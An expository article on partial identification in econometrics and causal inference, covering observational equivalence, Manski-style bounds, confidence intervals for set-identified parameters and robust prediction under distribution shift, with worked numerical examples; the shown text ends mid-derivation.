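# Partial identification of causal models and of robust predictors under distribution shift

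## What a training distribution can and cannot determine

A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and by how much. Partial identification means that data and assumptions together rule out some causal models but leave more than one possible. This matters for prediction because people often use a statistical model under conditions that differ from those behind its training data, and two causal models that agree exactly about the training data can disagree about the new conditions. Economists encountered the problem of choosing between causal models in the 1910s and 1920s, when they tried to work out supply and demand curves from market records. The study of how the remaining ambiguity affects predictors is newer.

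### Predictors, risk and shift

A predictor is a rule that uses the known features of a case, its covariates, to guess an unknown outcome. A hospital might use one to estimate a patient's chance of sepsis from age, vital signs and laboratory results. The risk of a predictor is its average loss over a population of cases, where the loss measures how bad each error is. Under squared loss, an error four times as large has sixteen times the loss.

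Risk depends on the population as well as on the predictor, so the same predictor can have low risk in one hospital and high risk in another. An environment is any condition with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a period, or an experiment. A distribution shift occurs when the distribution where a predictor is used differs from the one it was trained on.

Clinical models often become less accurate on patients from elsewhere. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review of models for intensive care, found that this probability often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 when models were tested on outside patients.

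A fall in a model's performance does not by itself show what caused it. In one comparison of hospitals, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examined a model that predicts readmission and found that the hospitals had extracted one of its features, on patient encounters, in different ways. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a similar problem in a hypothetical sepsis model, where the measurement process changes and the link between vital signs and sepsis does not carry over from site to site. More generally, it argues that a statistical description of a shift can leave the source of the shift ambiguous. Removing that ambiguity requires a description of how the data arise.

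### A drug, a dose and a hidden cause

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and unobserved noise. Unlike a regression line, each equation also describes what would happen to its variable if someone set the causes to new values. An intervention changes one equation, or the noise in it, and leaves the rest unchanged. *From Signals to Causes* (2026) treats distribution shifts in medicine this way, with new imaging devices and screening policies as the interventions. A hidden confounder is an unobserved variable that affects both the covariates and the outcome.

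Take one covariate, the dose X of a drug, and one outcome, the length Y of a patient's hospital stay in days, both counted as deviations from the average. The severity H of the illness appears nowhere in the records, but the doctors can see it, and they give sicker patients more of the drug. With invented numbers:

X = H + e₁

Y = −X + 3H + e₂

Here H, e₁ and e₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal coefficient of the dose is −1, so one more unit of the drug shortens the stay by a day. Least squares instead picks the slope b that minimizes the average of (Y − bX)². With unlimited data, this slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, which is 1/2. Patients on high doses stay longer because they were sicker to begin with, and the fitted slope combines the drug's benefit with the dose's correlation with severity.

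Even so, 0.5 is the best slope for forecasting at this hospital. Its risk is 5.5, compared with 10 for the causal slope of −1, which does not use the clue.

Suppose a second hospital follows a protocol that adds to each dose an amount unrelated to severity, with mean square m. This is an intervention on the first equation and leaves the second unchanged. The risk of the slope 0.5 rises to 5.5 + 2.25m, while the risk of the causal slope stays at 10, so the causal slope has the lower risk once m exceeds 2. At least for moderate shifts, a compromise slope can have a lower risk than either. At m = 2, a slope of −0.25 has a risk of 7.75, while the other two each have a risk of 10.

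Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study the version with many covariates. In their model, the covariates are the sum of a noise term and a shift whose distribution varies between environments. The outcome is a linear function of the covariates plus a second noise term. The two noise terms may be correlated, which represents hidden confounding. The linear function and the joint distribution of the noise stay the same in every environment. The model does not allow interventions on the outcome or on the hidden confounder, so it excludes cases such as a new hospital whose patients are simply sicker.

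Even so, the model covers more than covariate shift, in which the distribution of the covariates changes but the distribution of the outcome given the covariates does not. In the drug example, the protocol does not change the drug's effect, but a high dose at the second hospital is weaker evidence of severe illness, so the expected stay at a given dose changes. Reweighting the training patients so that their doses resemble those at the second hospital cannot correct for this change. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* tried reweighting on models that had mostly performed worse outside the hospital where they were trained, and it helped little. Hidden confounding could explain that result, but so could differences in how hospitals record the same thing.

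### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers at the first hospital have only records of X and Y, not the equations. They could estimate the least-squares slope with a standard error of about 0.17 from 100 patients, 0.017 from 10,000, and 0.0017 from a million. This sampling uncertainty shrinks with more data from the same source, but the least-squares slope differs from the causal coefficient by 1.5 at every sample size.

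A cleverer analysis of the same records would not help. Consider a rival model with no hidden confounder:

Y = 0.5X + e₃

where X is normal with variance 2 and e₃ is an independent normal variable with variance 5.5. In this model the drug is harmful, and each unit adds half a day to the stay. Both models give X a variance of 2, Y a variance of 6, and the pair a covariance of 1. Since every variable is normal with mean 0, those three numbers fix the whole joint distribution. Any statistic that anyone could compute from the records therefore behaves identically under the two models. They are observationally equivalent, which means that they imply exactly the same training distributions. What remains uncertain when the training distributions are fully known is identification uncertainty.

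Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps, first from the observations to their probability distribution and then from that distribution to the structural equations. To study the second step by itself, Koopmans assumed that the distribution was already known, although a finite number of observations can only approximate it. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, poses the same problem by asking what one could learn from an infinitely large data set.

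Training distributions can narrow down the possible values of a quantity without determining it. The quantity's identified set contains all the values consistent with the training distributions and the stated assumptions. The quantity is point-identified if this set has one member and set-identified if it has more than one. (*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) uses the terms slightly differently. It counts point identification as a special case of set identification, and doesn't call a quantity set-identified if the data exclude none of its values.) If two values of a quantity are observationally equivalent, no estimator can reliably converge to the true one as the data grow. Economists made little use of identified sets until Charles Manski began publishing worst-case bounds in the late 1980s.

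The definition of an identified set includes the assumptions, and these can narrow the set more than the data do. In the hospital example, the least-squares slope is point-identified, but the causal coefficient could be any number if the strength of the confounding is unlimited. If we assume that no hidden confounder exists, the coefficient's identified set is the single value 0.5, which has the wrong sign if the first model is the true one.

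### Supply and demand

The classic case of observational equivalence comes from commodity markets. In 1914 the economist Henry Moore fitted curves to records of prices and quantities and concluded that the price of a producers' good such as pig iron rises as its supply increases. Philip Wright, reviewing Moore's book the next year, replied that the upward line was probably closer to a supply curve, as *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) recounts. Changing business conditions had shifted the demand for iron, and prices and quantities had moved along the supply curve in response. Wright imagined manufacturers doubling or quadrupling their output because Moore's law led them to expect higher prices. The law could predict prices well enough while business conditions drove the market, but it would fail once the producers intervened.

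To see how little the records determine, suppose the demand curve is q = −p + u and the supply curve is q = p + v, where p is the price, q is the quantity, and u and v are unobserved shifts with mean 0. In each period the market settles where the two curves cross, which adds one point (p, q) to the records.

Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations. The prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as demand, then adds two fifths of the demand equation to three fifths of the supply equation and presents that as supply. With the slopes above, the fake demand curve has a slope of −1/3 and the fake supply curve a slope of 1/5. Every recorded point satisfies the fake pair exactly as well as the true pair, and the fake curves slope in the proper directions, so no number of observations can distinguish the two pairs.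 The same holds for any falling demand line paired with any rising supply line.

The two pairs of curves imply different policy effects. A tax of one unit on each item sold lowers the quantity by 1/2 under the true curves and by 1/8 under the fake ones.

Working (1927), in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, argues that what a line through the scatter of points measures depends on which curve moves more. Stock and Trebbi (2003), in *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?*, call Working's exposition influential but credit the earlier explanation to Wright's review, which gave it in less than a page that readers largely overlooked. Algebra makes the point exact. If u and v are uncorrelated, the least-squares slope of quantity on price is a weighted average of the two true slopes, and the weight on the demand slope is the supply curve's share of the total shift variance. When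 supply varies nine times as much as demand, the fitted slope is −0.8, fairly close to the demand slope of −1. When the two vary equally, the fitted line is flat and resembles neither curve. If only supply moves, the fitted line is the demand curve.

A weaker assumption can still narrow the set. Suppose that u and v each in fact have variance 1, and that an economist assumes only that they are uncorrelated. The two slopes must then multiply to −1. That rules out the prankster's pair, whose product is −1/15, but leaves −2 with 1/2, −1/2 with 2, and infinitely many others. Tamer credits Edward Leamer (1981) with the general result that the possible pairs lie on a hyperbola when the shifts are uncorrelated. The pair of slopes is now set-identified in the full sense, since the data exclude many pairs but leave more than one.

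Data on another variable can determine a curve that prices and quantities alone cannot. Koopmans's next example adds rainfall r to the supply of a crop, so that q = p + r + v, and assumes that rain has no influence on demand and is independent of u and v. An extra unit of rain lowers the price by 1/2 and raises the quantity by 1/2. The ratio of the change in quantity to the change in price is −1, the slope of the demand curve. A mixture of the two equations can no longer be mistaken for the demand equation, because it would include rainfall, which the model excludes from demand. A mixture can still be mistaken for the supply equation. If rain does not actually affect the crop, the data again cannot determine either curve.

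A variable used like this is called an instrumental variable, and Wright worked out the method in an appendix to a 1928 book on tariffs. Wet and dry years act as environments because the weather, which comes from outside the market, shifts one equation and lets us identify the other. Differences in dosing protocols between hospitals could likewise let us identify the effect of a drug.

### From the causal model to the predictor

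The two models of the drug show when someone who only wants predictions can safely ignore all this. If the second hospital's protocol has m = 10 and the drug shortens the stay, the best slope at that hospital is −0.75 rather than 0.5.

| Slope of the predictor | Risk in training, either model | Risk after the shift if the drug shortens the stay | Risk after the shift if the drug lengthens the stay |
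|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 28 | 5.5 |
| −0.75 | 8.625 | 9.25 | 24.25 |

The training records fix the first column of risks and cannot decide between the other two.

Kostin and colleagues describe such a problem by a robustness set, which contains the test distributions that a predictor must handle. Under a given causal model, a predictor's robust risk is its largest risk over that set, and the robust predictor is the one with the smallest robust risk. In the example, the robustness set could contain every protocol with a mean square of at most 10. The figures in the table would then be robust risks, since neither slope has a higher risk under a milder protocol than under the most extreme one. The robust predictor has a slope of −0.75 under one causal model and 0.5 under the other.

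The shift determines how much ambiguity about the causal model carries over to the best predictor. If the second hospital doses exactly as the first did, the best slope is 0.5 under both models, so we can choose it without knowing whether the drug works. At m = 1, the best slopes are 0 and 0.5. As m grows, they approach −1 and 0.5, and the gap between them approaches the gap between the two models' drug effects.

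## Bounds and confidence sets in econometrics

Measurement error, like hidden confounding, can allow several causal models to fit the same data. It led to some of the earliest bounds in economics. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, credits the statistician Corrado Gini (1921) and the economist Ragnar Frisch (1934) with early bounds on the slope of a regression whose covariate contains measurement error.

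### A slope between two regressions

Suppose that an outcome Y depends on a covariate X*, but the records contain only X, an inaccurate measurement of it:

X = X* + u

Y = βX* + e

The errors u and e are uncorrelated with X* and with each other, and all the variables have mean 0. In the records, X and Y each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5.

Since only X* affects both X and Y, the covariance equals β times the variance of X*, so the variance of X* is 0.5/β. It cannot exceed the variance of X, which is 1, so β is at least 0.5. The part of Y's variance that comes from X* is β² times 0.5/β, or 0.5β. This cannot exceed 1 either, so β is at most 2.

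Two regressions on the records give the ends of this range. Least squares of Y on X gives a slope of 0.5, which is correct if X contains no error. Least squares of X on Y also gives 0.5, which implies that Y changes by 2 per unit of X. That is correct if e is always zero and all the scatter comes from errors in measuring X. Every slope in between is also possible. A slope of 1, for example, requires X*, u and e to have a variance of 0.5 each. If all the variables are normal, these models are observationally equivalent, and the identified set for β is the interval from 0.5 to 2. A stronger correlation narrows the interval, and a correlation of 0.9 would give 0.9 to 1.11.

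The uncertainty about β doesn't matter to someone who forecasts Y from the same inaccurate X, because the best slope is 0.5 whatever β is, with a risk of 0.75 under squared loss. But if a clinic replaces its instrument with an exact one, the covariate becomes X* itself, which is a distribution shift like the new dosing protocol for the drug. The best slope is then β, which we know from the old records only to lie between 0.5 and 2. If β is 2, a slope of 2 predicts perfectly and the old slope of 0.5 has a risk of 0.56. If β is 0.5, the old slope still has a risk of 0.75, while a slope of 2 has a risk of 3.

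### Missing answers

Frisch's bounds depend on a linear model, whereas Manski's worst-case bounds begin without any model of the outcome. One early example concerned how many people who were homeless at a first interview had a home six months later. Interviewers could find only some of them again.

A survey with nonresponse has the same structure. Suppose that 80% of people answer a yes-or-no question and that 60% of those who answer say yes. The share of the population that would say yes is

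0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × q

where q is the unknown share among the people who did not answer. Since q lies between 0 and 1, the population share lies between 0.48 and 0.68. An analyst who assumes that the nonrespondents resemble the respondents sets q to 0.6 and reports a share of 0.6. The survey cannot refute that assumption, because it contains no answers from the people whom the assumption concerns.

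These bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without more data or assumptions. To prove this, we only need to find, for each value in the interval, a population consistent with the survey data. The share is 0.48 if every nonrespondent would say no, 0.68 if every one would say yes, and takes all the values in between as the fraction who would say yes varies.

For a numerical outcome, the width of the interval for the mean is the share of missing answers times the range of possible outcomes. Income has no fixed upper limit, so its mean has no upper bound when answers are missing. But if 80% of people report their incomes, the population median lies between the 37.5th and the 62.5th percentile of the reported incomes, whatever the others earn.

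Bounds can be correct without being sharp. In an example of Molinari's, two thirds of people answer a question, and their answers spread evenly from 0 to 3. At least 2/9 of the population must then lie between 1 and 2, because that share gave answers in that range. Suppose an analyst bounds the share of people below each threshold separately. The share below 1 lies between 2/9 and 5/9, and the share below 2 lies between 4/9 and 7/9. A distribution with 5/9 of people below 1 and 6/9 below 2 satisfies both bounds but puts only 1/9 of the population between 1 and 2. Each bound is sharp for its own threshold, but together they allow distributions that are inconsistent with the data. Econometricians call the set of distributions that satisfy such bounds an outer region. It never excludes the true distribution and is often easier to compute than the sharp set, but it makes the data look less informative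 than they are.

### Treatment effects and the price of assumptions

Estimating the effect of a treatment is also a missing-data problem, since nobody sees how a treated patient would have fared untreated. Suppose half of a population receives a treatment and outcomes lie on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean outcome is 0.7 in the treated half and 0.4 in the untreated half. If everyone received the treatment, the mean would be half of 0.7 plus half of an unknown number between 0 and 1, so it would lie between 0.35 and 0.85. If nobody received it, the mean would lie between 0.2 and 0.7.

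The average treatment effect is the difference between these two means. Its lowest possible value is 0.35 − 0.7 = −0.35 and its highest is 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65. Without data, it could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the data have halved the range. But with two treatments, the interval always has width 1 and always contains zero, so without further assumptions the data can never determine whether the treatment helps on average.

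Assuming that the treatment harms nobody raises the lower bound to 0 and leaves the upper bound at 0.65. Another kind of assumption concerns an instrumental variable, such as the clinic a patient attends. Suppose half the patients attend clinic A, which treats 80% of them, and half attend clinic B, which treats 20%. At both clinics the treated have a mean of 0.7 and the untreated a mean of 0.4. The mean if everyone were treated then lies between 0.56 and 0.76 at clinic A and between 0.14 and 0.94 at clinic B. If we assume that the two groups of patients would do equally well on average under the same treatment, their common mean must lie in both intervals, so it is between 0.56 and 0.76. By the same reasoning, the mean if nobody were treated lies between 0.32 and 0.52. The average effect is therefore between 0.04 and 0.44.

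| Assumption | Average treatment effect |
|---|---|
| None about outcomes, beyond the 0 to 1 scale | −0.35 to 0.65 |
| The treatment harms nobody | 0 to 0.65 |
| Patients of the two clinics are comparable | 0.04 to 0.44 |
| Both of the last two | 0.18 to 0.44 |
| Within each clinic, treatment is unrelated to how patients would fare | 0.3 |

The clinics are the environments here, as the wet and dry years were for the crop. If they treated the same share of patients, with the same results, comparing them would not narrow the bounds. Their data can also refute the assumption that their patients are comparable, and would have done so if the clinics' intervals for the same mean had not overlapped, because no single value could then have been in both.

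Manski argues for reporting the whole table because stronger assumptions give narrower conclusions but fewer people have reason to believe them, a tradeoff Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl had already warned in 1950 against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable. Molinari recommends starting from the data alone, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one shrinks the set. A reader who rejects an assumption can then use the last row that doesn't rely on it.

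The argument can rank two sets of assumptions by credibility only when one set includes the other. Two assumptions together cannot be more believable than either alone, but whether "harms nobody" is more believable than "comparable patients" depends on the drug and the clinics, and no theorem about bounds can settle that. Even the widest interval in the table relies on the assumption that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome.

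Random assignment identifies the average effect without such a choice if everyone complies. When some people don't comply, the average effect can again only be bounded, and Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived sharp bounds for binary treatments and outcomes. Even a perfect experiment doesn't identify some quantities, such as the share of patients a treatment cures. Suppose that half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated patients. The treatment may make no difference to anyone, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half, so the share it cures lies between 0 and 0.5.

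Covariates recorded before treatment can narrow the bounds on such quantities. Suppose that half the patients are men and half are women. Among men, 80% recover with the treatment and 20% without it. Among women, 20% recover with it and 80% without it. The treatment must then cure between 60% and 80% of the men and between 0 and 20% of the women, so it cures between 30% and 50% of all patients. In *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that a general version of this calculation gives the narrowest interval available from the covariates. They also show that the obvious estimate of the interval's ends can fail however large the sample. With a continuous covariate such as exact age, no two patients share a value, so one cannot average over patients with the same value. Their estimator therefore groups patients with similar covariates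 into cells, which become smaller as the sample grows.

### Sets of best predictors

In Frisch's problem, the best predictor for the training conditions was point-identified, but the causal slope was not. If the training outcomes are incomplete, even the best predictor for those conditions can be only set-identified. Incomplete outcomes are common in economic data. For example, some surveys record incomes in brackets to make people more willing to answer.

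Suppose a covariate X measures a worker's experience, in units of five years above or below the average. Half of the workers have X = −1 and monthly pay between 1 and 3 thousand dollars. The other half have X = 1 and pay between 4 and 6 thousand. The unknown mean pay is m₋ in the first group and m₊ in the second. The line that best predicts pay passes through both means, so its intercept is (m₊ + m₋)/2 and its slope is (m₊ − m₋)/2.

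The intercept can be anything from 2.5 to 4.5 and the slope anything from 0.5 to 2.5, but not every combination is possible. For example, a slope of 2.5 requires m₊ = 6 and m₋ = 1, which fixes the intercept at 3.5. The possible pairs form a diamond with half the area of the rectangle given by the two separate ranges, so the rectangle is another outer region.

*Asymptotic Properties for a Class of Partially Identified Models* (Beresteanu and Molinari, 2008) uses random sets to treat such problems in general. A random set is like a random variable, except that it assigns a set, such as a pay bracket, rather than a number to each person a survey might draw. To average a random set, one picks a value from each person's set, averages the picks, and collects the averages from all possible picks. The average of the brackets from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 6 is therefore the interval from 2.5 to 4.5, which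 is the range of the intercept.

If the survey recorded pay exactly, the intercept and slope of the best linear predictor would be

Σ⁻¹ (E[Y], E[XY])

where E denotes a population mean and Σ is the matrix with rows (1, E[X]) and (E[X], E[X²]). With brackets, each person contributes a line segment in place of a point, namely all the pairs (y, Xy) for which y lies in that person's bracket. The identified set is Σ⁻¹ times the average of these random segments. In the example Σ is the identity matrix, and averaging the segment from (1, −1) to (3, −3) with the segment from (4, 4) to (6, 6) gives the diamond.

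The averaged set is always convex, so how far it extends in each direction describes it completely. That distance is an average over people. The steepest possible slope, for instance, comes from assigning everyone with above-average X the top of their outcome bracket and everyone else the bottom, then running ordinary least squares. Replacing population means with sample means gives an estimate of the whole set, with an error that shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size. If the covariate is also bracketed, the identified set need not be convex, and tracing its boundary takes more computation.

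How much the possible predictors differ depends on the workers they are applied to. For workers with X = 1, they give a mean pay between 4 and 6 thousand dollars. For workers with X = 3, who have more experience than anyone in the data, the prediction is 2m₊ − m₋, which ranges from 5 to 11 thousand dollars. This range is three times as wide, even though the set of predictors is the same.

### Covering a value or covering a set

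So far we have computed the bounds as if the population distribution were known. In a real survey, the bounds are estimates. With 1,000 people in the yes-or-no survey, the estimated bounds of 0.48 and 0.68 have standard errors of about 0.016 and 0.015.

A 95% confidence set for the whole identified set must contain all of it in at least 95% of samples. One for the parameter must contain the true share that often, wherever in the identified set the share lies. Extending each estimated bound outward by 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence set for the whole identified set, because each end then has a 2.5% chance of falling outside. This confidence set runs from 0.449 to 0.709.

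Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed covering the true value instead, which allows a shorter interval. Suppose the true share is 0.48, the lower end of the identified set. The confidence interval can realistically miss it only by starting too high, because stopping too low would require the estimate of the upper bound to be wrong by more than ten standard errors. The researcher can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at the lower end alone, which means extending the interval 1.645 standard errors below the estimated lower bound. The same holds at the upper end, and a true share well inside the set is almost certain to lie in the interval. The interval now runs from 0.454 to 0.704.

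If everyone answers the survey, the identified set is a single point. The interval can then miss that point on either side, so it needs the usual critical value of 1.96. A rule that used 1.645 whenever an answer was missing would drop abruptly from 1.96 to 1.645 at the first missing answer. With one nonrespondent in a thousand, the identified set would have a width of 0.001, far less than a standard error, and the interval would contain a true value at the end of the set in only about 91% of samples. Enough data would fix this for any fixed width, but at every sample size some identified sets are so narrow that the rule fails.

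Imbens and Manski therefore let the critical value c depend on the width. Bugni, Obradović and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power Properties of Inference for Parameters with Interval Identified Sets*, give the equation that determines it. For 95% coverage it is

Φ(c + w) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and w is the estimated width of the identified set, divided by the larger of the two standard errors. At w = 0 the solution is 1.96. It falls to 1.77 when the set is half a standard error wide, to 1.68 at one standard error, and almost to 1.645 at two.

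More data would narrow the survey's interval by at most 0.05, because 0.2 of its 0.25 width comes from the missing answers. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 people would reduce the width to about 0.205. If an analyst assumes that nonrespondents resemble respondents, the same increase narrows the interval from 0.566–0.634 to 0.597–0.603, which would almost certainly exclude the true value if the assumption is even slightly wrong. Molinari recommends reporting the estimated identified set next to the confidence set, so that readers can tell how much of the width comes from sampling.

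The problem remains with Bayesian methods. Data cannot change the relative plausibility of two observationally equivalent values, so a Bayesian keeps the prior within the identified set. Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide showed in 2012 that the usual 95% credible set for the parameter lies inside the identified set in large samples. That credible set is therefore too short for an analyst who wants an interval that contains the true value in 95% of samples, wherever that value lies.

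Confidence sets now more commonly aim to cover the true value than the whole identified set, but Marc Henry and Alexei Onatski pointed out that a policymaker who wants robust decisions may prefer to cover the whole set. So may someone guarding a predictor against the least favorable causal model, since that model may lie at the edge of the identified set, which an interval for the true value can miss more often. Sometimes there is no single true value. For example, many survey respondents give a range when asked how likely an event is, if the survey lets them, and the average of their beliefs is then also an interval.

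When the quantity of interest depends on many unknown parameters, reading its range off a joint confidence set for all of them gives an unnecessarily wide interval. For example, in a regression with ten coefficients whose estimates are independent, the interval for one coefficient read off a joint 95% set extends 4.28 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96. Econometricians have developed methods that target the single quantity directly.

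### When the set may be very short

Stoye (2009), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski relied on an unstated condition. When the identified set is very short, their method must estimate its width much more accurately than its two ends. The survey meets this condition because its estimated width is the share of people who did not answer, which hardly varies from sample to sample when almost everyone answers. But if the lower and upper bounds come from different groups of people, the estimated width is as noisy as the bounds. A set of width zero can then look wide by chance, and the formula for c returns a value that is too small.

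Stoye's correction treats the estimated width as zero if it falls below a threshold, and then uses a critical value of about 1.96. If the width is above the threshold, the method uses the estimate, and the critical value moves toward 1.645. The researcher picks the threshold in advance, and it must shrink to zero as the sample grows, but more slowly than the standard errors do. The theory permits many thresholds, and the choice can change the result. With N people, two common choices are ln N/√N and √(ln ln N)/√N. For 1,000 people these are 0.22 and 0.04, so the width of the survey's identified set, 0.2, falls below the first threshold but above the second.

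The choice of interval depends on whether the estimated bounds can cross, which a researcher can usually tell before collecting data. In the survey, the estimated lower bound can never exceed the upper bound, because both use the same answers and differ only in how they fill in the missing ones. Bugni and colleagues prove that when the bounds cannot cross, Imbens and Manski's interval is valid and, in large samples, at least as good at excluding values outside the identified set as three alternatives that Stoye developed. The correction with a threshold sometimes does worse at this, and the protection it offers against crossing bounds is unnecessary here.

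When estimated bounds cross, the confidence interval can also be misleadingly short. Suppose that two separate samples give a lower bound of 0.56 and an upper bound of 0.50, each with a standard error of 0.02. Extending both outward by 1.645 standard errors gives an interval from 0.527 to 0.533. This interval is short because the bounds contradict each other, which suggests that one of the assumptions behind them is wrong, but a reader could mistake it for a precise estimate. If the bounds had crossed by slightly more, the interval would have been empty.

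*A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2020) prevents this by combining that interval with an ordinary 95% interval around a weighted average of the two bounds. In the example, the average is 0.53 and the combined interval runs from 0.502 to 0.558. Neither part would be valid alone, but the combination covers the true value in at least 95% of large samples if the assumptions hold and the two estimates are uncorrelated. If the assumptions fail, the interval still covers the weighted average, though Stoye concedes that it may be unclear why that number matters.

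### Bounds that are too wide to use

A common complaint about all these methods is that honest bounds are often useless. A health service deciding whether to fund a treatment learns little from an interval of −0.35 to 0.65. Manski's defenders can correctly answer that the width reflects the limits of the evidence, and that an analyst who reports 0.3 instead has added an assumption rather than information. However, the health service must still decide whether to fund the treatment, and this answer doesn't help it do so.

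Researchers seldom have to stop at the widest interval, which comes from assuming nothing. They can often narrow it with assumptions that many people would accept, even if these are too weak to identify a single value. Manski and John Pepper used such assumptions to study American laws that let people carry concealed handguns. A single estimate of the laws' effect on crime requires assuming that certain features of how crime responds are constant across states and years. They instead let those features vary by limited amounts and reported how the bounds on the effect changed with the limits.

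Such bounds can be narrow enough to determine the sign of an effect. Earlier research had found that a catheter for guiding treatment in intensive care raised mortality, but it assumed no hidden differences between patients who received the catheter and those who did not. Jay Bhattacharya, Azeem Shaikh and Edward Vytlacil dropped that assumption and used the day of admission as an instrumental variable, since doctors insert fewer of these catheters on weekends. As Molinari reports, they still found that the catheter raised mortality for some diagnoses from 30 days on. Their conclusion requires the day of admission to be unrelated to a patient's chance of survival, which would be false if weekend patients were sicker.

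The width of the bounds also depends on the quantity being bounded. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (Byambadalai, 2022) derives sharp bounds on what a population gains when a policymaker replaces one rule for assigning treatment with another. The ambiguity comes only from people whose treatment changes. The gain is lowest if the newly treated benefit least and those who lose the treatment had benefited most. Suppose that a new rule extends the treatment to a tenth of the population, and that the data on this tenth give the widest interval in the table, −0.35 to 0.65. The change in the population's mean outcome then lies between −0.035 and 0.065. This interval is a tenth as wide but still contains zero, so the policymaker must decide how to weigh a possible loss against a possible gain.

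## Linear causal models that fit the same training data

The hospital example in the first section had one covariate and one environment, and its records were consistent with a wide range of values for the drug's effect. Most predictors use many covariates, and their training data often come from several environments. With a linear model, we can calculate exactly how much of the causal effect such data determine.

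### The shift model

The first section described the model of Kostin and colleagues in words. In symbols, the covariates X and the outcome Y in every environment follow

X = A + η

Y = β*ᵀX + ξ

Here X is a list of d covariates, β* is the list of their causal coefficients, and β*ᵀX is the sum of each covariate times its coefficient. The noise terms η and ξ, which may be correlated, have mean 0 and are independent of the shift A. Only the distribution of A changes between environments. The shift can be a constant, such as a fixed increase in every patient's dose, or it can vary from patient to patient. In one training environment, called the reference, A = 0.

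Researchers observe X and Y but not A, η or ξ. Under squared loss, the risk of a linear predictor after a given shift depends on four features of the causal model:

- the coefficients β*
- the covariance matrix Σ of the covariate noise η
- the confounding covariance c, which lists the covariance of each entry of η with ξ
- the variance σ² of the outcome noise ξ

The space S of seen shift directions contains every direction in which some training environment shifts the covariates, and all linear combinations of those directions. Formally, S is the range of the sum of the matrices E[AAᵀ] over the training environments, where A is the covariate shift in an environment. A vector α is orthogonal to S if αᵀA = 0 in every training environment.

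If every environment has some shift, any one of them can serve as the reference. S then contains only the directions along which the other environments differ from the reference, and a shift that all the environments share is treated as part of the noise.

### Two drugs and two hospitals

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the doses of two drugs and Y is the fall in a patient's blood pressure, all measured as deviations from their averages at a first hospital. The numbers are again invented. At this hospital the doses are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so Σ is the identity matrix. Least squares gives slopes of (2, 1) and a residual variance of 1.

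A second hospital raises every patient's dose of the first drug by 2 units and changes nothing else. Its shift is A = (2, 0), so S contains only changes in the first dose.

| Population mean of | First hospital | Second hospital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁² | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| X₂² | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₁X₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁Y | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| X₂Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y² | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The confounding is the same at both hospitals, so it cancels out of the differences between their means. The means of X₁Y and X₁² are each 4 higher at the second hospital, so 4 = β₁ × 4 and β₁ is 1. Least squares overstated the effect of the first drug. For the second drug, the same comparison gives 0 = β₂ × 0, which is true for any β₂.

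Let a be a candidate value for β₂. At the first hospital, the least-squares slopes equal the causal coefficients plus Σ⁻¹c, which here is c. The slopes are (2, 1) and the coefficients are (1, a), so the confounding covariance c must be (1, 1 − a). The variance of ξ is the residual variance, 1, plus the variance explained by the doses, 1² + (1 − a)², for a total of a² − 2a + 3.

| Effect of the second drug, a | Confounding covariance | Outcome noise variance |
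|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 2) | 6 |
| 0 | (1, 1) | 3 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 3 |

If a = 2, the second drug works twice as well as its least-squares slope suggests. The slope is too small because doctors give more of the drug to patients whose blood pressure would otherwise have fallen less. If a = −1, the drug raises blood pressure and looks helpful only because doctors give more of it to patients who were improving anyway. Both models imply every number in the first table. Records of a million patients from each hospital would give precise estimates of those numbers but would not show whether the second drug lowers or raises blood pressure.

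Every real number a gives a valid model, so the identified set for β₂ is unbounded. It becomes bounded only with a further assumption, such as a limit on the size of β*.

### Why no analysis can recover the rest

The same argument works for any number of covariates and environments. In the reference environment, the covariates are pure noise, so

E[XXᵀ] = Σ

E[XY] = Σβ* + c

In an environment whose shifts have the matrix M, these become

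E[XXᵀ] = M + Σ

E[XY] = (M + Σ)β* + c

Subtracting the first pair from the second leaves M and Mβ*, so the training distributions determine both. Together, the values of Mβ* from all the environments determine the part of β* that lies in S, which Kostin and colleagues write as β^S. Every M maps any vector orthogonal to S to zero, so adding such a vector to β* changes none of these values.

This comparison uses only means of products, so one might hope that a cleverer method could extract more. To see that none can, take any α orthogonal to S. Since αᵀA = 0 in every training environment, αᵀX equals αᵀη. We can then add αᵀX to the outcome equation and subtract it again:

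Y = (β* + α)ᵀX + (ξ − αᵀη)

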